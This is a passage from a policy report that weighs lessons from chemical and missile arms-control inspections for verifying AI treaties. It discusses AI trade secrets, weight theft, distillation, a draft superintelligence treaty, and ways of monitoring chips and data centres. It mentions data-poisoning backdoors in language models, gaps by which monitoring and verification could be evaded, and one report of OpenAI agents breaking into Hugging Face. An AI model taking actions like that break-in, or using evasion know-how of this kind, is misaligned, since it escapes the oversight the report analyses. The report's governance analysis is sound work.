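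The host can't shrink the area by drawing its own boundary, because that boundary must include everything inside the one requested. A wider boundary might keep inspectors further from a sensitive building while they wait. That could matter because inspectors may start work outside the boundary as soon as they arrive there, and can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide.

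The delay also gives a guilty host time to clean up. To limit this, the rules require the host to log departing vehicles and let inspectors examine them under managed access. But the log might not start until 24 hours after the warning. Private cars and people on foot are exempt from inspection, so a small flask or a box of papers could get out.

Inside the boundary, the inspectors and the host negotiate access to each place. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has withheld is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

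The rules also limit what the accusing country can learn. Neither its citizens nor the host's may serve on the team. The accusing country may send an observer, who can talk to their embassy throughout, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees. The host also sees a draft of the report and can identify secrets unrelated to chemical weapons that should not be passed on. The OPCW decides whether to remove them, but it must do so wherever possible.

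### Samples

Covers do little to protect trade secrets from chemical analysis. Identifying every compound in a sample from a pesticide plant might reveal the catalyst, impurities and intermediate products, from which a chemist could work out much of the process. The host may therefore limit the analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and the substances they break down into. Inspectors then learn only whether the plant has handled a listed chemical.

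This rule protects companies well, but inspectors who follow it can miss a weapon that is not on the lists. The treaty bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, listed or not, while the rule limits the analysis to listed ones. The Soviet-designed Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists until 2020, two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. Before 2020, inspectors who accepted the limit could have tested a sample containing some of these agents and found nothing to report.

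Because of the lists, most companies are also never visited. The lists sort chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents with little or no peaceful use to chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A plant that makes a chemical in the bulk group has to be declared once it produces more than 30 tonnes a year, and becomes open to routine inspection at 200 tonnes. No country receives more than 20 inspections of such plants a year.

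### What American law added

The treaty requires a host to give "the greatest degree of access" it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. The host may not use those obligations to hide a violation, and if it restricts access it must offer other ways of answering the accusation.

Congress set detailed rules for inspecting companies in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government must first ask the company for its consent. If the company refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, similar to those the Supreme Court described in 1978. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

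A judge would thus have to assess another government's suspicions, which might be based on intelligence that government would not want to reveal in court. The accusing government must give its reasons when it requests the inspection, and the five days before entry leave time for a hearing. If the judge still said no, the United States could argue that it had provided all the access its Constitution allowed. No court has had to decide such a case.

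Other parts of the act bar inspectors from looking at financial, pricing, sales, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. They also let a company sue the US government over harm that OPCW inspectors cause, which partly makes up for the OPCW's own immunity from liability. Samples that inspectors take in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

The most controversial provision lets the president refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. The convention contains no such right. Supporters of the treaty objected that other countries could copy the exception, and that a government hiding weapons could use it to avoid inspection. The sampling rule has the same weakness, since the accusing country would have to trust a laboratory in the country it accused.

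### The record so far

By 9 March 1999 OPCW inspectors had carried out about 430 routine inspections, a third of them at industrial sites. Levy reported that the inspections had mostly gone smoothly, and an early survey rated hosts' cooperation above average in 90 per cent of cases. She thought these first years had shown that inspectors could work without exposing companies' data. By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had conducted 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

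The early disputes were about paper records. Some governments claimed the right to copy everything that inspectors had collected, including their notebooks. Others said the treaty protected notebooks like inspectors' other papers, and that inspectors would hesitate to write anything critical if the host could read it. Levy sided with the second group. However, a host that can't read the notebooks can't check that inspectors are obeying the ban on recording unrelated information.

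Governments also resisted sharing the results of inspections with one another. That protected companies but left other members to take the OPCW's word that a country was complying.

No finding that an inspector leaked a company's secrets appears to have become public. That is moderately good evidence against such leaks, since companies that lost valuable secrets would have had reason to complain. But a competitor who received a stolen formula would not announce it, and the company might never learn how it got out. At least one breach of confidentiality that did not involve a company is public. In February 2020 the OPCW announced that an investigation had found that two former officials breached their obligations over its inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Internal documents from that inquiry had reached the press.

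Outsiders may be a greater danger to trade secrets than inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers whose car, parked beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, held equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW is an attractive target because it collects confidential information from most of the world's governments. Inspectors' good behaviour does not protect its files from hackers, but the rule that inspectors should take away as little as possible limits what can be stolen.

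No country had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect. Opponents had predicted that governments would use such inspections for "fishing expeditions" into other countries' industrial secrets, which has not happened. But managed access has also never been tested by a real accusation at an unwilling company. Britain hosted an exercise in February 1998 to test whether a site could protect commercial data and still answer a challenger's concerns. According to Levy, it mainly showed that inspectors needed more practice with their equipment and procedures.

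Governments have preferred other kinds of mission to challenge inspections. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom involving the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. Most concerned attacks, so they had little to do with protecting a factory's secrets. The OPCW also reported that 51 of its 193 members had not named the airports or other entry points that a challenge team would use. That could delay an inspection meant to start at 12 hours' notice, even before anyone discussed access to a building.

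### Why the United States rejected inspections for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. International staff would have visited a random selection of these sites and could have investigated suspected violations.

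In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft, even with further changes. He argued that it would not improve verification or deter cheats, and that it would endanger national security and confidential business information. Wasil and colleagues mention only the concern about proprietary information, not the American claim that the inspections would not have worked.

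Drug and biotechnology companies had lobbied against random visits. They had more to lose from a sample than chemical companies did, because a chemical sample might reveal part of a recipe, but a smear from a fermentation tank could contain the living organism that makes the product, and a competitor could grow it. The companies also worried that a visit might lead the public to associate them with germ warfare.

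A ban on biological weapons was also harder to verify than one on chemical weapons. Chemical inspectors can concentrate on plants that handle tonnes of listed substances, but a biological weapons maker can grow a tiny culture in the same tanks that a vaccine factory uses, then sterilise them before inspectors arrive.

Supporters of the protocol replied that it gave the visited country control over access, so companies could refuse to show anything sensitive. Chemical companies were already hosting inspectors under the CWC without obvious harm. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits and then criticised the draft for being weak.

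They could also point to practice visits. In the 1990s Britain carried out several at pharmaceutical and other biological sites and held one jointly with Brazil. The organisers reported that hosts had been able to protect commercial information while visitors formed a reasonable idea of whether a site's work matched its declaration. The visits were good evidence against the companies' fears. They were little help in judging whether inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts, as in the chemical trials, were cooperative and had no weapons to hide.

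The supporters' best answer to the companies was that hosts would control access, but this control also gave American officials reason to doubt that a visit would find anything. Stronger inspection rights would have addressed those doubts but increased the companies' opposition. The negotiations collapsed in 2001, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspection process.

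## What could a rival's inspector take from an AI developer?

American drug companies feared a smear from a fermentation tank because a competitor could grow the organism in it. Companies that build advanced AI face a similar danger, because their main product is a computer file that can be copied. The file contains the AI model itself, in the form of "weights", a huge set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data.

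No treaty yet lets a rival government's inspectors into an AI company, so there is no record of such visits to study. The best evidence comes from thefts and accusations of copying, which show what rivals want and how they already try to get it.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divided AI developers' secrets into models, algorithms, data and hardware. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, until 2023. An inspector might also want information about a developer's customers, security and staff.

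| What the developer protects | How it could leave with a visitor | Nearest equivalent at a missile plant |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | On a storage device | A finished missile |
| Training methods and research ideas | In the visitor's memory | A production process |
| Code | On a device or in photographs | Engineering drawings |
| Training data | On a device | Materials and test records |
| Chip and data-centre designs | In documents, and partly by looking | Machine tools and factory layout |
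| Customers' and military work | From screens, labels and usage records | Unrelated programmes in the same buildings |
| Security arrangements | By walking through them | Fences, alarms and guard posts |
| Staff who might be recruited | As names and impressions | Workers who meet resident monitors |

### Weights and ideas

Toner estimated that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to steal. A portable drive that records one gigabyte a second would take about 67 minutes to copy a four-terabyte file. An inspector would also need to reach a machine that holds the weights and have permission to read them, which an alert escort should be able to prevent.

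Someone who stole a model's weights would gain far more than someone who photographed a missile. The thief would have a working model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training can cost, though he would still need chips to run it. The developer would keep its own copy and might not notice the theft. The security chief of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has said he spends almost half his time "thinking about protecting that one file", according to Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Some developers don't have this worry because they publish their weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model.

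Research ideas are much easier to carry out of a building. Toner wrote that a secret about how to design or train a model often amounts to a few sentences, perhaps only one. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda, pointed out that experiments use most of the computing power at many leading developers. A single sentence can therefore convey what a developer learned from months of expensive computing.

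Suppose an inspector walks past a whiteboard showing that a company can halve its training costs by changing the order in which a model sees its data. He could remember this and write it down in his room that evening. A crossed-out idea could also help, since it might save his country's developers from repeating a failed experiment.

A glimpse of a rocket motor is much less useful. It might show an engineer the motor's size and the shape of its casing, but he would still need the propellant recipe, tooling, test stands and probably years of work. A rival AI developer already has chips, software and researchers, and could start testing the whiteboard idea within days. But even Mahmood, who considers the threat severe, said that stolen trade secrets, unlike stolen weights, often take significant extra effort to use. An idea is most useful to a rival that already works at a similar scale.

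The INF Treaty's size rule, which kept inspectors out of small spaces, would do little to protect an AI developer, because model weights fit on a pocket-sized drive and ideas take up no space.

### Data, customers and staff

An inspector could not memorise the trillions of words in a training set, but he could learn which companies supply them, and that might be enough for a rival to steal the data. In early April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American developers, without having to enter a developer's building or network. Toner thought much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced models.

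Inspectors might see customers' secrets while checking something else. Developers study how people use their models to catch misuse, so they hold records of who asked for what. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. An inspector who asked how a developer polices misuse might see similar records about banks, hospitals or government agencies. American hosts had a comparable problem with the unrelated offices at Air Force Plant 19.

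Test results can also be sensitive. Toner recommended that developers give the US government the results of tests of their models' abilities in cyberattacks and in developing biological and nuclear weapons. A rival's inspector could use the same results to estimate what American forces might do with the models.

Mahmood warned that an employee who spies can help hackers choose their targets. An inspector could give some of the same help by noting which teams can reach the weights, which doors need two people to open and who seems unhappy at work. According to Mahmood, Chinese hackers have already sent OpenAI employees personalised phishing emails. Such emails would be more convincing if the sender knew what the recipient was working on that week.

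Hosts might also worry that an inspector could sabotage a model. Mahmood cited research from October 2025 in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to create a "backdoor", a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in models with 13 billion weights. But developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, so a saboteur could put the documents on a website without visiting the developer.

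### Data centres and research offices

A data centre, where thousands of specialised chips train and run models, is the part of an AI company that most resembles a missile plant. It occupies a large building, and inspectors could count the chips without reading the data being processed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compares disclosing the location of data centres with what states accepted for nuclear power stations and even missile bases. It says chip users may dislike having inspectors near sensitive information, but that states took this risk in nuclear arms control.

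A count of the chips would show how much computing power a country had, much as a count of launchers shows how many missiles it could fire. To find out what the chips were training, inspectors would need to look at the software, where the trade secrets are.

An expert walking through a data centre could also learn how the operator connects, powers and cools its chips. The chip designs would be harder to exploit because, like rocket motors and unlike research ideas, they have to be manufactured. Toner noted that stolen designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

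An AI research office has almost nothing for an inspector to count. Its work consists of conversations, messages and code, and a permitted project can look the same as a banned one until someone reads the details. Portal monitoring would not help much either, because an AI researcher's results leave over the same network as everyone's email, whereas every missile at Votkinsk had to leave through a gate. Because AI has so many civilian and military uses, the theory about widely used technologies implies that close inspection would also expose a great deal of unrelated work.

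### The Google engineer

An employee committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and, starting in May 2022, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

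Prosecutors said Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than 1,000 files totaling roughly 14,000 pages, and they built their case around 105 documents, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*. The files described Google's chips, the networking between them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding meanwhile founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google identity card to make it seem that Ding was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

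In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

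The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

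Toner and Mahmood testified in April, before the ruling, and both cited the espionage verdict. Mahmood also said that a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts, but the Justice Department announcement he cited does not mention such a meeting. The case now shows that an employee stole from Google for his own business, but not that a government sent him.

An inspector could not have taken as much as Ding did, because Ding had an employee's access for months, while an inspector would have a few days and an escort. But Ding had to take the pages because he was stealing engineering detail, which is hard to remember. Even with all of them, he does not seem to have got far, since his lawyers told the court that his company, Zhisuan, was defunct. An inspector looking for research ideas would need much less time.

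### Copying from outside

Rivals can also learn from a model by using it. In "distillation", a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors do it to them, and their terms of service forbid it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic later named seven Chinese companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar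 Claude en secreto* (2026). That is over nine times the February total, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. In September American intelligence and security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Moonshot has denied building its models this way. Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department in July that distillation was a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. But Reuters also found descriptions of the practice when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, so Anthropic's claims are not the only evidence that it happens.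 It is less clear how much the practice helps.

Mahmood noted that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and argued that only copying would produce such a steady gap. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and credited their researchers with real innovation. Her view fits better with the limits of distillation, which mainly supplies training data and cannot be used to steal a whole model. Distillation also reveals little about the original developer's research methods, which are what a visitor to its offices would be best placed to learn.

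### How much would an inspector add?

Toner told Congress that the commercially sensitive information inside AI companies is "already vulnerable to espionage". In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how it develops its technology. Ideas also leave legally, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Mahmood said that trade secrets are hard to protect because so many engineers, researchers and support staff need them. A few escorted inspectors seem like a small addition to the people who already have access.

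Published security assessments partly support this view. Toner cited a 2024 RAND Corporation study that found many areas where leading developers could improve their security immediately. Mahmood cited a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose unnamed insiders believed that foreign governments regularly stole the weights of leading models. If they were right, an inspector would add little to the risk of weight theft. But Toner's examples of actual thefts involved ideas, hardware and data, not the weights of a leading model.

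One reason to fear a visit is that an inspector has advantages other spies lack. An inspector could ask a researcher what a project is for, while a hacker has to find the important sentence among millions of messages. Under rules like those of the INF Treaty, the escort would have to give some explanation. The inspector could also visit several developers and compare them, and an idea they had all adopted would probably be worth copying. An inspector might also risk less than Ding, who went to prison. An INF or START inspector caught stealing would normally just have been sent home.

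Both arguments can be put in one formula. Let p be the chance that a rival gets a particular secret by other means while it is still valuable, and q the chance that an inspection reveals it. If the two are independent, the inspection raises the rival's chance by

q(1 − p).

If q is 10 per cent, the inspection adds 4 percentage points to the risk when p is 60 per cent and 9 when p is 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an inspector adds more risk at a company that guards its secrets well. The formula understates the danger if inspectors and hackers help each other, because the two chances are then no longer independent.

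The argument from existing leaks weakens as developers stop those leaks. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, unnamed sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published technical evidence for this. If the claim is true, rivals switch to whatever routes remain open, which could come to include an inspection.

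If Chinese developers usually match an American advance in about seven months, an inspector who carries an idea home on the first day might save them most of that time. The American company would then lose most of its lead, whereas a delay of the same length would matter little to a missile programme that takes a decade.

The argument that inspectors add little risk is therefore strong for data centres, where an inspector could count chips without learning much that a rival could use, but weak for research offices, especially at a developer with good security. How much inspectors would need to see in those offices depends on the agreement. Toner argued that the information of most public interest, such as test results and the goals that developers train their models to pursue, overlaps little with trade secrets. She was discussing disclosure to the American government, independent auditors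 and the public. A rival government would also want to know that nobody had faked the results, so its inspectors might ask for the code and training records that the developer most wants to hide.

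## Which protections could AI developers and states reuse?

Hosts of arms inspectors relied on eight main protections: screening, escorts, equipment checks, shrouding, rehearsal, portal monitoring, managed access and, under some treaties, a right to refuse. Most suit a data centre, where inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but fewer would help in a research office, where the sentence on a whiteboard that inspectors need to read can also be the secret the host needs to protect.

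No government has agreed to receive a rival's inspectors at either kind of site. The little evidence available comes from proposals, early research on monitoring methods, and the outside evaluators whom two American developers let in during autumn 2026.

### A draft treaty with inspectors in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that verifying it could leak sensitive information. Even so, the draft specifies what American and Chinese inspectors would see in each other's AI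 facilities.

It limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. Developers could not train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than some leading models needed in mid-2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would first submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. Inspectors at the training site would then check that the code used only techniques from an approved list.

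Developers most want to hide their code, data and methods. The draft protects these by having the host supervise and log access, and by barring inspectors from taking away storage devices or data. But an international technical body could also demand copies of the model during training and at the end, and would share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing. Even if the host searched every inspector, it would still depend on that body to keep a complete model safe.

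Article X of the draft requires the body to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, and to keep secure channels for reports. The article sets no classification levels or penalties, though the chemical weapons inspectorate has both. The body would need them at least as much, since the same kind of hackers would target its files.

A leak would do less damage under this treaty than it would today, because the treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable. A rival that learned a better training method could not lawfully use it for a large training run. But it could save the method and use it after leaving the treaty, so a leak could still harm the host.

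### Choosing, escorting and equipping the visitors

A host could protect a data centre by negotiating which professions the inspectors come from. Electricians and network engineers can count chips, check seals and read power meters, and few of them would recognise a valuable training method. START let hosts refuse inspectors only on narrow grounds so that they could not exclude missile specialists. An AI agreement could reserve AI specialists for the few visits that need them.

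An inspector in a research office has to understand the research to tell whether the treaty allows it, and anyone who understands it can also use it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government would struggle to find a qualified inspector with no past or future ties to a competitor. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture, meaning their internal design, even from friendly outside evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

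Escorts would still work well in a data centre, which has few workers and long rows of similar cabinets. In a research office they could keep a visitor away from keyboards but not stop him from reading. Interviews are even harder to manage. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, and the researcher's own government could oversee the conversation. An overseer could cut off a question about a secret method, but his presence would also make a researcher unlikely to report a violation.

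Equipment checks may be the easiest measure to copy. INF escorts examined what inspectors brought. A host of AI inspections could instead bar inspectors from bringing any electronics and lend them its own computers. Anthropic has done this with METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

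A rival's inspectors would worry that a computer borrowed from the host showed them false records. To reassure them, the host could supply ten identical, unused machines, from which the inspectors would pick one to work on and another to take home and dismantle. The machine they took home would never have held any of the host's data, and the host could not know in advance which one they would choose. This would make tampering risky, but it would not expose false data that the host put on a machine it had not tampered with.

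A newer problem is that inspectors can have too much material to read. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated, and had six days on site in all. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

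Inspectors from a rival state would face the same volume of records. They would be unlikely to trust the host's AI to search for the host's own violations, and the host would be unlikely to let a foreign AI search its files. Missile inspectors did not have this problem because they never needed a tool that could read documents.

### Covers and rehearsals

Inspectors at a missile plant could accept a desk-sized cover because it was too small to hide a missile stage. But the draft treaty requires governments to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers and draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles. Inspectors searching for undeclared clusters could therefore rule out very few rooms by size.

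Inspectors could rule out more buildings by their electricity supply if the limit on cluster size were higher. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the chips alone draw about 7 megawatts, and few buildings have that much power. A lower limit therefore means the host has to open more unrelated buildings. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they want to catch small clusters, and they expect it to be hard to enforce.

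Covers would work well in a declared data centre, where the host could hide customers' names, network diagrams and screens while leaving the chips in view. In a research office, the host could also wipe whiteboards and switch off screens, but inspectors would then have almost nothing left to check, and the host might have wiped off evidence of the banned research.

Rehearsal would help at both kinds of site, and most in research offices, where managers may not realise what a visitor could learn. A company could send a researcher from another team on a one-hour escorted tour, ask her to write down what she learned, and have an engineer judge which of her notes a competitor could test. This would take a few days of staff time. If the notes repeatedly contained usable ideas, the company would know before any foreign inspector arrived that its covers and escorts were not enough.

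### Watching what goes in and out

Monitors could watch a data centre's power supply, its link to the outside network and the gate through which chips arrive. The gate is the closest match to Magna. Under the draft treaty, each government would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and destroy broken ones only under supervision. Monitors at the gate could check serial numbers against the register without entering the computer halls.

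Inspectors might not need to visit a site to confirm where AI chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways for the United States to check that exported chips stay where buyers said they would. It describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as invasive only while inspectors set it up. A newer method sends a message from a trusted server at a known place and times the chip's reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after 5 milliseconds, which includes the trip there and back, means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. This method exposes almost nothing about the host's work, but it also can't show inspectors what the chip is computing.

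The draft treaty lists tamper-proof cameras and readings of power, heat and network traffic. It would also let the technical body limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training a model moves far more data between chips than running one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train a large model. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any data. Training methods that needed less communication would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft also bans research into them.

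Timing is the largest difference from a missile plant. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit. If the work divided perfectly among the chips, 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. Real training loses some efficiency at that scale, but a team that visited twice a year could easily miss a banned run. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

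A portal for data might fill part of that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, focuses on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of on individual chips. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone later given the data can check that the two match. Monitors could therefore check a host's declared records against the fingerprints without storing its customers' messages. The method supplies only raw evidence of what the computers did, so other checks would have to establish whether the declared work was genuine and permitted.

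Scher and colleagues compare this with INF portal monitoring and conclude that watching from outside would give only clues. They expect reasonable assurance would also require some combination of cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and inspectors inside the building.

### Tests that return only an answer

Inspectors and hosts could use a computer to apply managed access at a data centre. Suppose a host declares that its data centre spent a week running an existing model for customers, and has kept records. Inspectors choose a few hours of the work at random, and a secured computer with no outside connection repeats the calculations. It displays only whether the results match the records, so inspectors never see the model's weights or the customers' questions.

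The draft treaty includes this kind of rerun. The idea has a precedent in nuclear verification, where British and Norwegian scientists began work in 2007 on a detector that would measure a warhead's radiation but show inspectors only a red or green light. Inspectors have to trust that such a device has no hidden switch that turns every light green, and the host has to trust that it has no hidden memory that stores the measurements.

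AI chips are not yet secure enough for inspectors to rely on remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could probably bypass today's versions. They cite a 2024 estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing framework whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers do not yet consider that level feasible.

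Visits, cameras and seals already work at scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Nobody has yet tested combining such equipment with reliable evidence of what AI chips are doing in a data centre whose owner may want to cheat.

In a research office, managed access would mean choosing projects at random, as chemical inspectors may choose buildings. If a developer has 50 projects and one is banned, an inspector who opens five has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. In the earlier invented deterrence example, a government complied only if its chance of being caught was above 30 per cent. To exceed that, the inspector would have to open more than 15 projects, exposing nearly a third of the developer's research to a rival. This calculation holds only if the host lists every project and the inspector recognises the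 banned one.

Refusing inspection would work differently for chips and research offices. When inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A host could therefore keep a piece of work secret by stopping it, and still prove that nothing banned was running on those chips from then on. This would be expensive, but a missile plant had no such option. Closing a research office to inspectors would not prove that banned work had stopped, because the researchers could carry on elsewhere.

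The draft also allows challenge inspections at suspected sites if an executive council approves them. At first only the United States and China would sit on the council, and its proactive decisions would need both votes. If that rule covers these approvals, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty would then be closer to START, where a host could refuse an inspection, than to the chemical weapons rules, where only a large majority can stop one.

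Military and intelligence data centres would face less intrusive checks, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier to accept but admit that it could look unfair. START included a similar compromise for bombers.

### Pricing a portal at a data centre

At the Congressional Budget Office's rates, staff and transport at Magna cost $12 million to $21 million a year in 1990 dollars, or about $30 million to $53 million at today's prices. This gives a rough idea of what a host would pay to staff a portal at a data centre.

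Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips for a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, excluding buildings, power and cooling. The staffing cost barely depends on the size of the site, so it falls steeply as a percentage of chip spending as sites grow.

| H100 chips, or their equivalent | Cost of chips | Portal staffing per year, as a share of chip cost |
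|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.3 billion | 10–17% |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 1–1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | $31 billion | 0.1–0.2% |

The true figure would probably be higher, because people who understand AI computing earn more than the soldiers and contractors at Magna did. The Magna estimate allowed for up to 60 staff on each of 15 shifts a year, with 42 paid days per person per shift, or 37,800 paid days a year. The annual bill would be about $113 million at $3,000 a day, or 3.6 per cent of the chip cost at the middle site. Communications security like that around Magna would add a one-time $250 million, though a data centre that already encrypts its traffic should need less.

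Staffing is therefore a minor expense at the largest data centres and a serious one at small ones. This supports a provision in the draft treaty that would let the technical body require governments to gather their chips at fewer sites. The estimate leaves out lost business, which could matter more. If inspectors' questions kept a tenth of the chips at the middle site idle, $310 million of equipment would go unused.

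### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside an AI developer and check its safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge and promised the evaluators "employee-like access". These arrangements are the closest thing yet to hosting inspectors in an AI research office.

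Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA reported that the METR team has roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Most of the published detail about these agreements comes from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length.

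| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the company's own risk staff see them | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
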